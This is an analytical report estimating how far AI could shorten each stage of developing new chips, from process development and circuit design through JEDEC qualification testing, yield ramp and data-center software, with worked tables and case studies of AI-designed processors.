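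AI also has less data to learn from than the size of the industry suggests. Chip makers keep their recipes and failures secret, and equipment makers know things about their machines that their customers don't. Records can be poor even within one laboratory. *AI and the future of epitaxy* (Bastiman and Lorente, 2026) describes scattered data, inconsistent units and machines that do not share information. Bastiman and Lorente's company sells software to fix these problems. Some knowledge is also hard to write down. Rapidus licensed a process that IBM had already developed, but still sent more than 150 engineers to New York to learn it.

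Some problems appear only when the whole process runs at high volume, and this is the hardest limit to remove. For one generation, TSMC adopted a new insulating material between its wires. Chiang recalled that it passed every reliability test in development, then caused failures as production grew. TSMC had to bring back the old material in a hurry. Texas Instruments had the same experience with the new insulator. TSMC's development data would have contained no such failures for an AI to learn from.

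### A range for the stage

The table applies these arguments to the three-year stage.

| Case | Full rounds | Thinking per round (months) | Short loops and measurement per round (months) | Full run per round (months) | Total (months) | Stage speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 36 | 1 |
| Low | 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | 20 | 1.8 |
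| High | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

In the low case, AI speeds up the analysis, but all six full runs are still needed because the important problems come from interactions between steps. In the middle case, better recipe search and virtual fabrication make two of them unnecessary. In the high case, a third run is also unnecessary, and AI schedules the development line well enough to save a month on each of the remaining three. These reductions are judgments, because nobody has measured how many full runs AI saves in developing a new transistor.

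The equipment maker Applied Materials expects a gain close to the middle value from its new research center in Silicon Valley. Electronics Buzz's *Applied Materials, SCREEN Partner on Advanced Wafer Cleaning Tech at EPIC Center* reports that the center aims to cut the time from early research to full-scale manufacturing by as much as half. Much of that gain is supposed to come from chip makers and suppliers working side by side instead of one after another, which AI does not provide.

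A new transistor that engineers can make with existing machines and model with well-calibrated simulators could approach the high value. If it needs a new kind of machine, the low value is more realistic, because engineers cannot start these rounds until that machine exists.

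## Circuit design and verification before manufacture

Chip designers can start work once a factory has a process design kit, even a provisional one. This stage takes about two years in the middle estimate. Designers do almost all of the work on computers and don't have to wait for wafers until the design is finished, so AI should be able to shorten this stage more than most others.

### From architecture to final layout

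Architects first decide how many computing units and how much memory the chip should have, and how data should move between them. They usually test these choices on a rough simulation of the programs the chip will run. Mistakes at this stage can stay hidden for a long time; for example, a chip with too little memory can pass every later check and still disappoint its users.

Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) description of the circuit, which defines what each part of the chip does in every clock cycle. Verification begins as soon as there is some RTL to test. Engineers run test programs on a simulation of the circuit, compare the results with those of a trusted model, and trace each difference to its cause.

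Engineers cannot test every possible input to a circuit. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs per second would take about 10²² years. Engineers therefore measure coverage, the share of the code and of a list of planned situations that their tests have exercised. They also use mathematical proof where they can.

Simulation becomes very slow for large chips, so engineers load the design into an emulator, a machine whose reprogrammable hardware imitates the chip. Synopsys (2026), which supplies the emulators, reports that AMD used emulation models with up to 20 billion logic gates for the MI455X, a data-center graphics processor (GPU).

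For the physical layout, software arranges and connects standard cells, small ready-made circuits such as a single logic gate. Signals usually have to arrive within one clock cycle, which lasts 0.625 nanoseconds at 1.6 gigahertz. If a signal arrives late, engineers may move cells closer together or rewrite the RTL, which then needs more verification.

The final checks compare the layout with the factory's rules and the intended circuit, and test its timing at different temperatures and voltages. Krishna and colleagues describe a last-minute RTL change as the most expensive and painful part of chip design for human teams, because it undoes finished work and can introduce new bugs.

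### Verification takes about half the time

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry, found that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are behind schedule. Even if AI made all the other work instant, design and verification together would be only about twice as fast.

Few chips work well enough the first time. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), an article about the same survey written by Siemens' chief verification scientist, Harry Foster, reports that only 5% of respondents on chip projects had first-silicon success, meaning the first manufactured version needed no respin. The figure was 14.4% in 2024. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that this was already the lowest in more than 20 years and that the decline was especially steep among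 companies that used to buy chips and now design their own.

The survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. Many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, so the results are more relevant to data centers but may not represent simpler chips. Foster warns that the data do not show what caused the decline.

One possible cause is that more faults come from interactions between parts of the system. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a finished product can fail under real operating conditions even when every block is correct, the tests reach their coverage targets and the software starts in emulation. An AI that checked only individual blocks would miss such a fault, even if it checked them perfectly.

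In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of survey participants reported using AI beyond trials, most often to find the causes of failures and to write tests. Only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, so the higher figure does not show that most teams use AI agents. Despite this wide use of AI, the industry is still behind schedule, though projects might have been even later without it.

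Better verification can also save time after this stage. Suppose a respin takes six months, and two more months of checking would reduce the chance of needing one from 95% to 50%. The checking would avoid 2.7 months of respin time on average, so the project would finish about three weeks sooner. If AI did the same checking in two weeks, the project would finish more than two months sooner. The circuit design stage would still take two weeks longer, because the time would be saved during validation.

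### Four results from 2026

In 2023, *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* had already described software that generated a processor in less than five hours. People needed about 5,000 hours of work to design an equivalent one. If 25 people could have split that work equally, they would have finished in about five weeks. The software's processor could run Linux and was about as fast as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from 1991.

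Four results from 2026 better show what AI can do now. Krishna and colleagues at the start-up Verkor had an agent design a small processor, and the start-up Architect Labs announced an AI accelerator called Redwood. OpenAI reported improvements to parts of its Jalapeño chip and to parts of AMD's processors. Webindia123's *AI models deliver up to 14% chip design gains in AMD collaboration* (2026) gives the figures.

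| Result | Task for the AI | Human role | Check | Distance from a manufactured product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verkor's processor | Turn a 219-word specification into a layout, in 12 hours | Wrote the specification and ended the run | Comparison with a software model of the processor, and timing reports | Far: no chip, and a process that exists only for research and teaching |
| Redwood | Turn a specification into a verified accelerator with its software, in under two weeks | Two architects wrote the specification | Simulation, proof and a trial on reprogrammable hardware | Fairly far: no chip, and only projections of its speed and power use |
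| Jalapeño blocks | Make two computing units smaller | Engineers led the design of the chip | Tests on manufactured chips | Close: the chip exists and is nearing deployment |
| AMD blocks | Improve parts of a GPU and a central processor | AMD supplied optimized designs and adopted some of the changes | Synopsys software, and AMD's own checks of the central processor | Close: AMD has sent some changes for manufacturing |

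AI did the most independent work on the designs that were furthest from production.

#### Verkor's processor

The agent wrote a design proposal, reviewed it, built each part and tested it. It then ran programs on the simulated processor and checked every result against Spike, a standard simulator for RISC-V, the open instruction set the processor uses. In one case, the processor jumped to a new place in a program but still carried out an instruction it should have skipped. The agent traced the signals and found the circuit was not discarding instructions it had already fetched.

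The finished design reached 1.48 gigahertz in timing analysis, slightly below the target of 1.6. Its layout is 70 micrometers on each side, so about 160,000 copies would fit on a large, 800-square-millimeter data-center chip. Krishna and colleagues report that the agent also fixed faults in a much more complex processor and had no particular trouble with millions of lines of code. They still consider experienced architects essential, because the AI models sometimes made poor design choices and underestimated how much work a change would take.

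Writing the 219-word specification also took human expertise. One line limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction to 1.5, and without it the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor. A person had to know that this limit mattered and what value to set.

Some people in the industry suspected the task was easier because the models had seen open RISC-V designs in training. This concern applies less to the agent's later accelerator, which implements a recent compression method with far fewer public designs to copy.

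#### Redwood

Architect Labs' AI produced the RTL, tests, drivers and kernels for Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and similar devices. The design runs language models at 250 megahertz on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Architect Labs reports that every block reached more than 95% coverage and that the first version it moved to the FPGA had no bugs.

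An FPGA can show that Redwood's logic works, but not whether the layout of the Redwood chip would meet its timing or power targets, because an FPGA's cells and wires differ from those of a custom chip. Architect Labs projected that Redwood would deliver 1.75 times the throughput of an Nvidia Jetson module if Samsung made it with an 8-nanometer process, but this would have to be confirmed on a manufactured chip.

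The company can regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a specification change, except for runs on the whole chip, whose length depends on the design software. That exception matters more for a data-center chip because it has far more circuitry to simulate and lay out.

Other projects involve people more closely. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and tested a processor, while a person set the goals, suggested major features, approved the work and decided when to stop. The recorded work included 115 simulations and 40 FPGA versions but only four runs on the physical board.

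#### Jalapeño and AMD

The AI's changes to Jalapeño cut standard-cell area by about 13% in its vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. OpenAI confirmed them on manufactured chips, which is the most demanding check of the four. But the AI improved only two units within a design that people had already planned, so the effect on the whole chip is smaller. If those units filled a third of the chip, a 12% reduction in their area would free 4% of the chip's area.

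For AMD, the models rewrote RTL that engineers had already heavily optimized. The largest gain was 14% on parts of AMD's flagship GPU, but the measure covers performance, power and area, so the finished GPU will not necessarily be 14% faster. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on its next flagship CPU.

A rewritten circuit is easier to check than a new design, because Synopsys software can verify that it behaves the same way as the original. A new design has no original, so engineers have to work out what correct behavior is before they can test for it.

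### A year of progress in five months

OpenAI described the AMD result as roughly a year of progress in less than five months. The Tom's Hardware summary, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026), described it as a year of chip development condensed into under five months, which is a different claim.

Suppose AMD's engineers normally improve a GPU block by 14% a year, and AI achieves the same improvement in five months. The block then improves 2.4 times as fast, but the GPU's release date also depends on the other blocks, verification of the whole chip, layout and manufacturing. If AMD had already fixed the date for sending the design to the factory, customers would get a better GPU on the day already planned.

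The faster work would bring the release forward only if AMD would otherwise have delayed the chip until this block was 14% better. Even then, it would save at most the seven months cut from the work, and less if another part of the chip was also late.

When AI improves a circuit design in a way that raises each chip's performance, forecasters of computing power should count that gain only as performance. Also treating it as a shorter development time would count it twice.

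### Designing with an unfamiliar device

None of these four results involved a new kind of transistor. Verkor's agent had a complete process design kit, even though no factory runs the process, and the other teams worked with well-understood silicon.

If the new device is a transistor that still works as a switch, engineers can reuse most of the RTL and its tests, but they need a new library of standard cells. For each cell, they have to draw a layout and calculate its delay and power use across many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. The chip also needs memory cells and circuits that send signals on and off it. Both are harder to design than standard cells and often need test chips.

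AI and ordinary automation can do much of the library work quickly. Suppose engineers want to simulate each of a library's 1,000 cells under 20 sets of conditions. At ten minutes per simulation, 100 computers would finish in about 33 hours. But the simulations use the factory's device models, so engineers have to rerun them when measurements on new wafers change a model.

An immature transistor model can also mislead an AI agent. Verkor's agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would make signals arrive sooner, which is wrong for hardware. It recovered because the timing reports showed the real delays. With a new transistor, these reports might also be wrong, and the agent could spend days improving a circuit for a transistor that the factory cannot make. Designers can allow for such errors by leaving extra time for each signal, but the chip then runs more slowly than it could.

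AI may still be especially useful here because it speeds up repeated work. If the factory updates its device model three times, and designers need three months to redo the layout and checks each time, the updates take nine months. Cutting each round to one month would save six months.

Circuits are harder to design when the device does not work as a switch. Ordinary design tools assume that each signal is a 0 or a 1 and that every logic gate restores it to a clean value. In an optical circuit, light weakens as it travels, the circuit's behavior can change with temperature, and small errors can build up from one part to the next. Designers need different simulators and have to connect them to the tools for the ordinary electronics on the same chip. AI could write much of that software, but only measurements on test chips can show whether the simulators' predictions are right, so circuit design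 also has to wait for wafers.

### Shorter projects or better chips

There is some evidence that AI saves calendar time in chip projects. In *Scaling AI for silicon* (2026), Microsoft engineer Erik Berg describes a system that gives AI models access to specifications, test logs and records of earlier bugs. The system cut many debugging tasks from hours to minutes. Losing a senior engineer delayed one small verification team by weeks, whereas similar losses had typically delayed earlier projects by about three months.

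In that example, AI limited a delay, and the comparison with earlier projects is informal. Berg also notes that hardware takes far longer than software to compile and simulate, which limits how quickly engineers or AI agents can try successive changes.

Some delays have little to do with engineering speed. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* attributes a delay of at least six months to design changes, staff shortages and high turnover. AI could help new staff take over unfinished work. But if AI also makes design changes seem easy, managers may ask for more of them late in the project.

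Companies had shortened chip design before today's AI agents existed. In 2024 AMD wrote that the industry had cut design cycles for AI chips from 18–24 months to 12. SemiAnalysis reports that Arm, which licenses processor designs, claimed to have taken a project from start to working chip in 13 months by supplying circuit blocks it had already verified and laid out. For a chip that reuses many blocks, AI's savings should therefore be measured against a baseline of about a year.

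Teams can also use AI's gains to improve the chip. OpenAI used AI to fit more computing power into Jalapeño while staying on schedule. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the project, but also credit generous spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team.

Krishna and colleagues expect both kinds of benefit. They predict that teams will finish the most complex designs in three to six months instead of 18 to 36, and that companies will explore many more designs, including chips for markets that are now too small. AMD's Alex Starr is less specific, saying in *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* that faster progress from concept to product is likely to come over time.

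A company with a regular release date has good reason to choose a better chip over an earlier finish. Finishing the design early brings in no extra sales if the factory or the memory supplier isn't ready. A start-up that is running out of money would probably choose to finish sooner. For a new device, designing more test circuits could also help, because engineers could learn more from each wafer.

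### A range for familiar and unfamiliar devices

For a familiar device, the estimates start from 24 months, the middle value in the working range, half of it spent on writing and verifying the logic. For an unfamiliar device, they start from the high value, 36 months, because engineers also have to build cell libraries and adapt their tools.

| Case | Libraries and tools | Architecture | Logic and verification | Layout and final checks | Total | Stage speedup |
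|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, without AI | 0 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| Familiar, low | 0 | 3.5 | 8 | 6.5 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Familiar, middle | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Familiar, high | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar, without AI | 9 | 5 | 12 | 10 | 36 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, low | 8 | 4.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar, middle | 5 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 21 | 1.7 |
| Unfamiliar, high | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 |

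In the low cases, AI mainly speeds up debugging and test writing, as it already does for many teams. In the middle cases, agents do most of the work on individual blocks, but people still settle the architecture, and whole-chip simulations are still slow. The high case for a familiar device matches Krishna and colleagues' forecast, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a data-center-sized chip. The high case for an unfamiliar device also requires the factory's models to be accurate early.

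Both the breakdown of each total and the reductions are judgments. None of the figures relies on Jalapeño's schedule, so they can be tested against it.

The speedups assume that teams use all of AI's gains to finish sooner. In the middle case for a familiar device, AI saves 14 months. A team that spent seven of those months improving the chip would finish in 17 months, which would make this stage only 1.4 times as fast as without AI.

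## Validation and manufacturing ramp

Designers can often correct a mistake within a day while the chip is still a design file, but correcting one after manufacture can take months. Validation and the manufacturing ramp each take about a year in the middle estimates. AI can speed up the analysis in both stages, but much of the time goes to running lifetime tests, processing wafers and waiting for machines to be delivered.

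### The first weeks with a new chip

Bring-up is the work of getting a new chip to run its intended software. Engineers first limit the chip's power supply and check how much current it draws, because a short circuit could destroy one of the few samples. They then start its clocks, read a known value from it, test its memory and run small programs.

Preparation can greatly shorten bring-up. Microsoft's *Maia 200* reports that AI models ran on the Maia 200 accelerator within days of the first packaged chips' arrival, and that the time from the first chips to the first data-center rack was less than half that of comparable projects. Microsoft credits detailed simulation before manufacture and early tests of the network and liquid cooling, not AI. But AI agents could do some of this preparation for other chips, since much of it is writing simulators, drivers and test programs.

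Debugging is slower on a chip than in a simulation, partly because engineers have limited control over a finished chip, as *Chat Debugging* notes. They may have to wait for a fault instead of triggering it. Suppose a fault occurs at random, once every ten hours on average. Even if a fix failed, the chip would have a 5% chance of running 30 hours without a fault, so a convincing test of the fix takes more than a day. Ten chips running at once could finish that test in three hours.

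AI can search the records of a failure. *Back to the Future* (Yang, Lobov and Karpati, 2026) describes agents that store a simulation's signals in a database and turn an engineer's questions into database queries. The system answered about 95% of 150 test questions correctly. A real chip records far fewer signals than a simulation, so the same agents would have less to search. The first version of OpenAI's Jalapeño, for example, had only limited tracing (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026, *OpenAI Jalapeño*). OpenAI says its models helped with bring-up but gives no figure for the time they saved.

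Engineers can sometimes work around a fault without making a new chip. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang et al., 2025) describes how Meta updated the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, to limit the effects of design defects. If only a respin (revising the design and manufacturing the chip again) will fix the problem, engineers first try to find all the other faults, because each one they miss could require another respin.

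Engineers next measure performance. Suppose they test 30 chips at ten voltages, five temperatures and 20 clock speeds, with one minute per test. One machine would need three weeks for all 30,000 tests. But if each chip, at a given voltage and temperature, works at every speed up to some limit and fails above it, engineers can find that limit with five well-chosen tests instead of 20. That reduces three weeks to about five days and requires only ordinary software. AI could improve on this by choosing the programs most likely to expose a weakness.

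A fast chip may still fail after a year, so validation includes qualification, which tests whether chips made by the production process will last. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that Jalapeño samples were running at the clock speed and power planned for production, but qualification was still under way two months later.

### A six-week test for years of use

JEDEC, the chip industry's standards organization, publishes a common set of qualification tests. The table lists some of the requirements in its *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018).

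| Test | Number of chips | Conditions | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation at high temperature | 77 from each of three lots | 125 °C, maximum supply voltage | 1,000 hours |
| Storage at high temperature | 25 from each of three lots | 150 °C | 1,000 hours |
| Heat and humidity | 25 from each of three lots | 85 °C, 85% relative humidity, maximum supply voltage | 1,000 hours |
| Operation at low temperature | 32 from one lot | Maximum supply voltage | 1,000 hours |
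| Temperature cycling | 25 from each of three lots | Repeated changes between −55 °C and 125 °C | 700 cycles |

No chip may fail any of these tests. Laboratories can run them side by side on different chips, so the 1,000-hour tests take about six weeks in total. The three lots must not be consecutive. All the chips must come from the factory and process that will make the product, so early samples from a research line do not count.

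The high-temperature test relies on the fact that heat speeds up many kinds of damage. The Arrhenius equation describes this:

rate = A × exp(−E / kT)

T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and A is a constant for the process that causes the damage. E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that the process has to overcome. If the damage happens ten times as fast, the chip reaches the same condition in a tenth of the time. The acceleration factor AF is therefore the rate during the test divided by the rate in use. A cancels out, which leaves:

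AF = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

At an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV), a device ages about 78 times as fast in a test at 125 °C (398 K) as in use at 55 °C (328 K). A 1,000-hour test then represents about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years. JEDEC gives this example and another for 0.4 eV. *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, a NASA presentation (Chen, 2023), also considers 0.3 eV.

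| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 hours | Test time needed to represent five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 23 days |
| 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years | 5 months |
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months | 9 months |

Operating temperature matters just as much. If a chip with an activation energy of 0.7 eV ran at 85 °C in a data center instead of 55 °C, the factor would fall to 9.8, and the same test would represent only 1.1 years of use.

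Even a test with no failures leaves considerable uncertainty about the failure rate. Chen gives the formula for the highest rate that remains plausible after such a test. For 231 chips tested for 1,000 hours at 125 °C, it is about one failure per 100,000 chip-hours, at 90% confidence. If chips fail 78 times faster at that temperature than in use, a data center running 100,000 of them continuously could still lose about 110 a year. If they fail only 12 times faster, it could lose about 730.

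This calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant, which isn't true once parts begin to wear out. Testing more chips for less time doesn't solve that problem. Testing 2,310 chips for 100 hours also gives 231,000 chip-hours, but no chip runs for more than 100 hours.

### Why a new device may need longer tests

Engineers can use hours of testing to estimate how many years ordinary silicon will last because they know how it usually fails. JEDEC's *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry* describes a publication that lists known failure mechanisms with their activation energies or acceleration factors. A transistor with a new channel material may fail by a mechanism that nobody has listed.

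If engineers assumed an activation energy of 0.7 eV for a failure mechanism whose true value was 0.4 eV, they would approve the chip for nearly nine years of use when the test had covered the equivalent of only 1.4 years. The test results would not reveal the mistake, because every chip would have passed.

Extra heat can also hide a problem. JEDEC warns that storage above 180 °C can suppress stress migration, in which mechanical stress moves the metal in a chip's wiring. A very hot test can also create voids in the metal that would not form in normal use. If engineers suspect a new failure mechanism, the current edition of the standard, JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022), advises them to first find out how that mechanism responds to stress instead of using the listed conditions.

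To measure an activation energy, engineers can age groups of chips at different temperatures and compare how long they last. Suppose failures appear after 1,000 hours at 125 °C. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the same failures take about 9,800 hours, or more than 13 months, to appear at 85 °C, and thinking faster does not shorten that wait.

AI might shorten testing by predicting failures from small early changes, such as a drift in the voltage that switches a transistor. These predictions would be fairly safe if similar transistors had always drifted along the same curve. But for a new mechanism, part of the test's purpose is to establish the shape of that curve.

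Engineers can also start testing how the transistor wears out before the product chip exists. Chen describes two levels of qualification in JEDEC's guidelines for factories, the first on specially designed test structures and the second on working circuits. Wear-out tests can therefore begin during process integration, but they must continue on the final process, and a late change to the gate insulator could make months of results irrelevant.

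### Raising yield

Yield during the ramp depends on how many defects remain in the process. If they fall at random, a simple estimate is:

yield = exp(−chip area × defects per unit area)

A large data-center processor might have an area of 800 square millimeters, or 8 square centimeters, so that about 60 fit on a wafer.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield | Working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|
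| 0.5 | 2% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 45% | 27 |
| 0.05 | 67% | 40 |

Designers can make some defective chips usable by including spare parts. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño can still be used when some of its cores or memory channels are defective. But spare parts do not help if a defect damages something that the whole chip needs.

Defects are harder to find in a new type of transistor. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, told Semiconductor Engineering that gate-all-around transistors would bring new kinds of defects buried inside the structure. Factories would also have to measure each sheet in a transistor's stack, because an average for the stack can hide a bad one. If a machine detects such a defect soon after the step that causes it, engineers don't have to wait for a finished wafer to find it.

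The ramp seems to take one to two years, based on recent leading processes. It took about two years for Samsung's gate-all-around process and a little over one for Intel's. In 2020 Semiconductor Engineering reported that TSMC planned to begin volume production about a year after risk production for a process that kept the older FinFET.

A product built on a familiar process can move faster. Shan and colleagues report that the package for Rubin, Nvidia's data-center processor, taped out in October 2025 and that systems were starting to reach customers in August 2026. Those ten months include manufacturing, validation and the beginning of the ramp, but not TSMC's development of the process or the time Nvidia will take to reach full volume.

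### Machines, packaging and memory

Even with high yield, a company can ship only as many processors as the rest of production can handle. A data-center processor usually shares its package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data much faster than ordinary memory. If a company can make 10,000 good processors a month, package 6,000 and buy memory for 7,000, it can ship only 6,000, and raising processor yield would not increase that number.

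Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* calls advanced packaging the industry's chokepoint. OpenAI, Google, Meta and others compete for the same TSMC packaging lines, and Futurum expects this could hold back Jalapeño's deployment more than design did. In October 2026 Futurum also reported that Intel was short of substrates, the base layers of chip packages.

More capacity requires more machines, and delivery times depend on the machine and on how many other factories are ordering it. Suppose a machine takes 12 months to arrive and three months to install and test. A company that waits for a chip to pass validation before ordering would then wait 15 months for the machine to be ready, while ordering a year before validation ends would reduce that wait to three months.

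Building a new factory takes even longer, 18 to 24 months on average according to the Semiconductor Industry Association. Engineers must then tune its machines to make good chips. If the device needs a kind of machine that nobody sells yet, the delay is part of process integration and can last many years.

### What AI can speed up in production

Factories have for years used machine learning to classify defects. The commentary *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* reports that more than 1,500 installed Applied Materials inspection systems use it to separate real defects from noise. Recent ramp times therefore already include some of AI's benefits, so only further improvement should count as a new speedup.

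Newer AI could connect a pattern of defects with machine logs, maintenance records and electrical tests, then suggest the likely cause. This could save weeks of analysis and occasionally an entire learning round.

Factories could also run fewer tests on each chip. Wang describes a study by the chip maker NXP of products that each go through 41 to 164 tests. The study proposed dropping 42–74% of the tests for some products. The share of test time saved could be much smaller, because some tests take far longer than others. Dropping tests early in the ramp would also be risky, because the mix of defects is still changing and a test that rarely finds a bad chip may be the only one that detects a new problem.

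Wang cites a McKinsey estimate that using AI for scheduling and other factory operations can raise equipment throughput by about 3–5% in selected applications. Suppose a company adds machines steadily and would reach its target output in ten months. If AI made every machine 5% more productive, the company would reach the target about two weeks sooner. The gain would be smaller if AI improved only machines that were not limiting production.

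Some larger gains come from better computing rather than AI. Wang reports that graphics processors have made certain calculations for chip masks 40 to 60 times faster. According to *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, preparing a mask this way takes one night instead of two weeks. This could save up to two weeks in a respin, but the new wafers would still spend months in the factory.

### Saving time without AI

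Companies can shorten both stages by spending more or taking more risk. As with faster wafer runs, the time saved does not count toward AI's speedup.

A company can start all three qualification lots without waiting for results from the first, but a design fault could then make all three useless. It can also choose a faster test. JEDEC's *Highly-Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)* treats 96 hours at 130 °C as equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C for parts that absorb moisture quickly enough. This shortens the test from about six weeks to four days, but only for damage that engineers already understand.

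Reusing an existing design saves time too. JEDEC accepts one lot instead of three when a new product belongs to a family that has already qualified, which usually means it has the same process and design rules, and similar circuits. Meta (2026) says its modular designs let it release an AI chip every six months or less, compared with one to two years for the industry. A company that introduces a new transistor gives up much of this advantage.

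Ordering machines, packaging and memory before validation ends can save the most time, but the company may have to pay for capacity it cannot use. The risk is smaller if other products can use the same machines, but equipment made for one unusual device might have no other buyer.

A company can ship chips before testing is finished. Suppose it installs 5,000 chips six weeks early, each worth $20,000, and there is a 5% chance that the remaining tests reveal a fault that requires replacing them all. The expected replacement cost is $5 million. If the chips use an unfamiliar transistor and the chance of such a fault is 40%, the expected cost rises to $40 million, not counting interrupted work.

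A company that uses the chips in its own data centers may accept this risk more easily than one that sells them, because it can watch for failures and move work to other machines. It still could not claim to meet JEDEC's standard until the chips had passed all the required tests.

### Speedup ranges for validation and the ramp

The validation estimates start from 12 months for a chip with a familiar device. They start from 24 months for a chip with an unfamiliar device, because engineers also run the 13-month ageing test described above. All times in the table are in months.

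| Case | Bring-up and debugging | Performance measurement | Preparation and analysis for qualification | Lifetime tests | Total | Stage speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, without AI | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 1 |
| Familiar, low | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Familiar, middle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Familiar, high | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| Unfamiliar, without AI | 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 13.5 | 24 | 1 |
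| Unfamiliar, low | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 23 | 1.04 |
| Unfamiliar, middle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13.5 | 20.5 | 1.2 |
| Unfamiliar, high | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 1.4 |

The test lengths come from the calculations above, but the other times are judgments. Wang uses hypothetical speedups of 1.05 to 1.5 for testing and qualification after manufacture, and the middle estimate for a familiar device falls within that range. The high estimate assumes that AI helps other companies prepare as well as Microsoft did for Maia 200. If engineers can finish the long ageing test during process integration, the estimates for a familiar device also apply to an unfamiliar one.

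These totals leave out respins. Suppose a respin adds six months without AI and only five with it, because most of that time is spent in the factory. Validation of a familiar device would then take 18 months without AI and 13.5 months with AI in the middle case, a speedup of 1.3. If better checking before manufacture avoided the respin, validation would take 8.5 months instead of 18, a speedup of 2.1. Part of that gain would come from work in the circuit design stage.

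The estimates assume that the ramp takes 12 months without AI. Engineers need three rounds of learning, each taking one month to find the causes of bad chips and three months to run new wafers. Meanwhile, the company needs ten months to secure enough machines, packaging and memory. The ramp lasts as long as the slower of the two.

| Case | Yield rounds | Time to good yield (months) | Time to enough capacity (months) | Ramp (months) | Stage speedup |
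|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 3 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 10.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 2 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1.3 |
| High | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 |

In the low case, AI halves the time needed to find causes. In the middle case, it also eliminates one yield round and raises machine throughput by 5%. Capacity then sets the length of the ramp, so removing another yield round would save no time by itself. The high case assumes that higher yield reduces the number of machines needed. Raising yield from 45% to 67%, for example, gives the same number of working chips from a third fewer wafers. The high case also assumes packaging and memory suppliers can keep up.

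The ramp speedups exceed Wang's hypothetical range of 1 to 1.1 for manufacturing, but that range covers making and assembling a chip rather than improving yield over several rounds. Even the low ramp speedup may be too high if the company needs a new factory and starts building it only when the ramp begins. Two years of construction would take longer than all three yield rounds, so AI would shorten the ramp only if it sped up construction.

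## Software adoption and installation in data centers

A chip that has passed validation still has to run people's models in a working data center. The middle estimate for this last stage is one year. AI can greatly shorten the programming but has less effect on the time needed to install racks, cooling and electricity.

### From a model to a chip

Developers usually describe an AI model as a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, without specifying how a particular chip should carry them out. Several layers of software do that:

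- The driver lets a server control the chip, load programs onto it and move data.
- The compiler translates programs into the chip's own instructions.
- Kernels carry out the individual operations.
- Communication software divides a model among many chips and passes results between them.
- The serving system groups requests from many users, sends them to chips and stores the earlier part of each conversation.

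Engineers also have to check a model's answers, because a faulty kernel can make them wrong without crashing. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a kernel for AMD's chips that used a piece of memory without clearing it first. A model using it still wrote fluent text but scored zero on a test of school mathematics. AMD fixed this in June 2026, but at one workload size the score was still about 80% instead of 94%.

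Even one missing kernel can delay a deployment. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, reports that the company's advertising models use more than 200 different operations to prepare their data. If a new chip has no kernel for one of them, Meta may have to prepare the data on separate servers. In one service, this raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds, just under the 100-millisecond limit.

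### Nvidia's head start

Nvidia's version of this software, CUDA, includes ready-made code and debugging tools, and the company has relied on it for two decades, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. Most AI developers have Nvidia chips, so they usually write and tune their programs for CUDA first.

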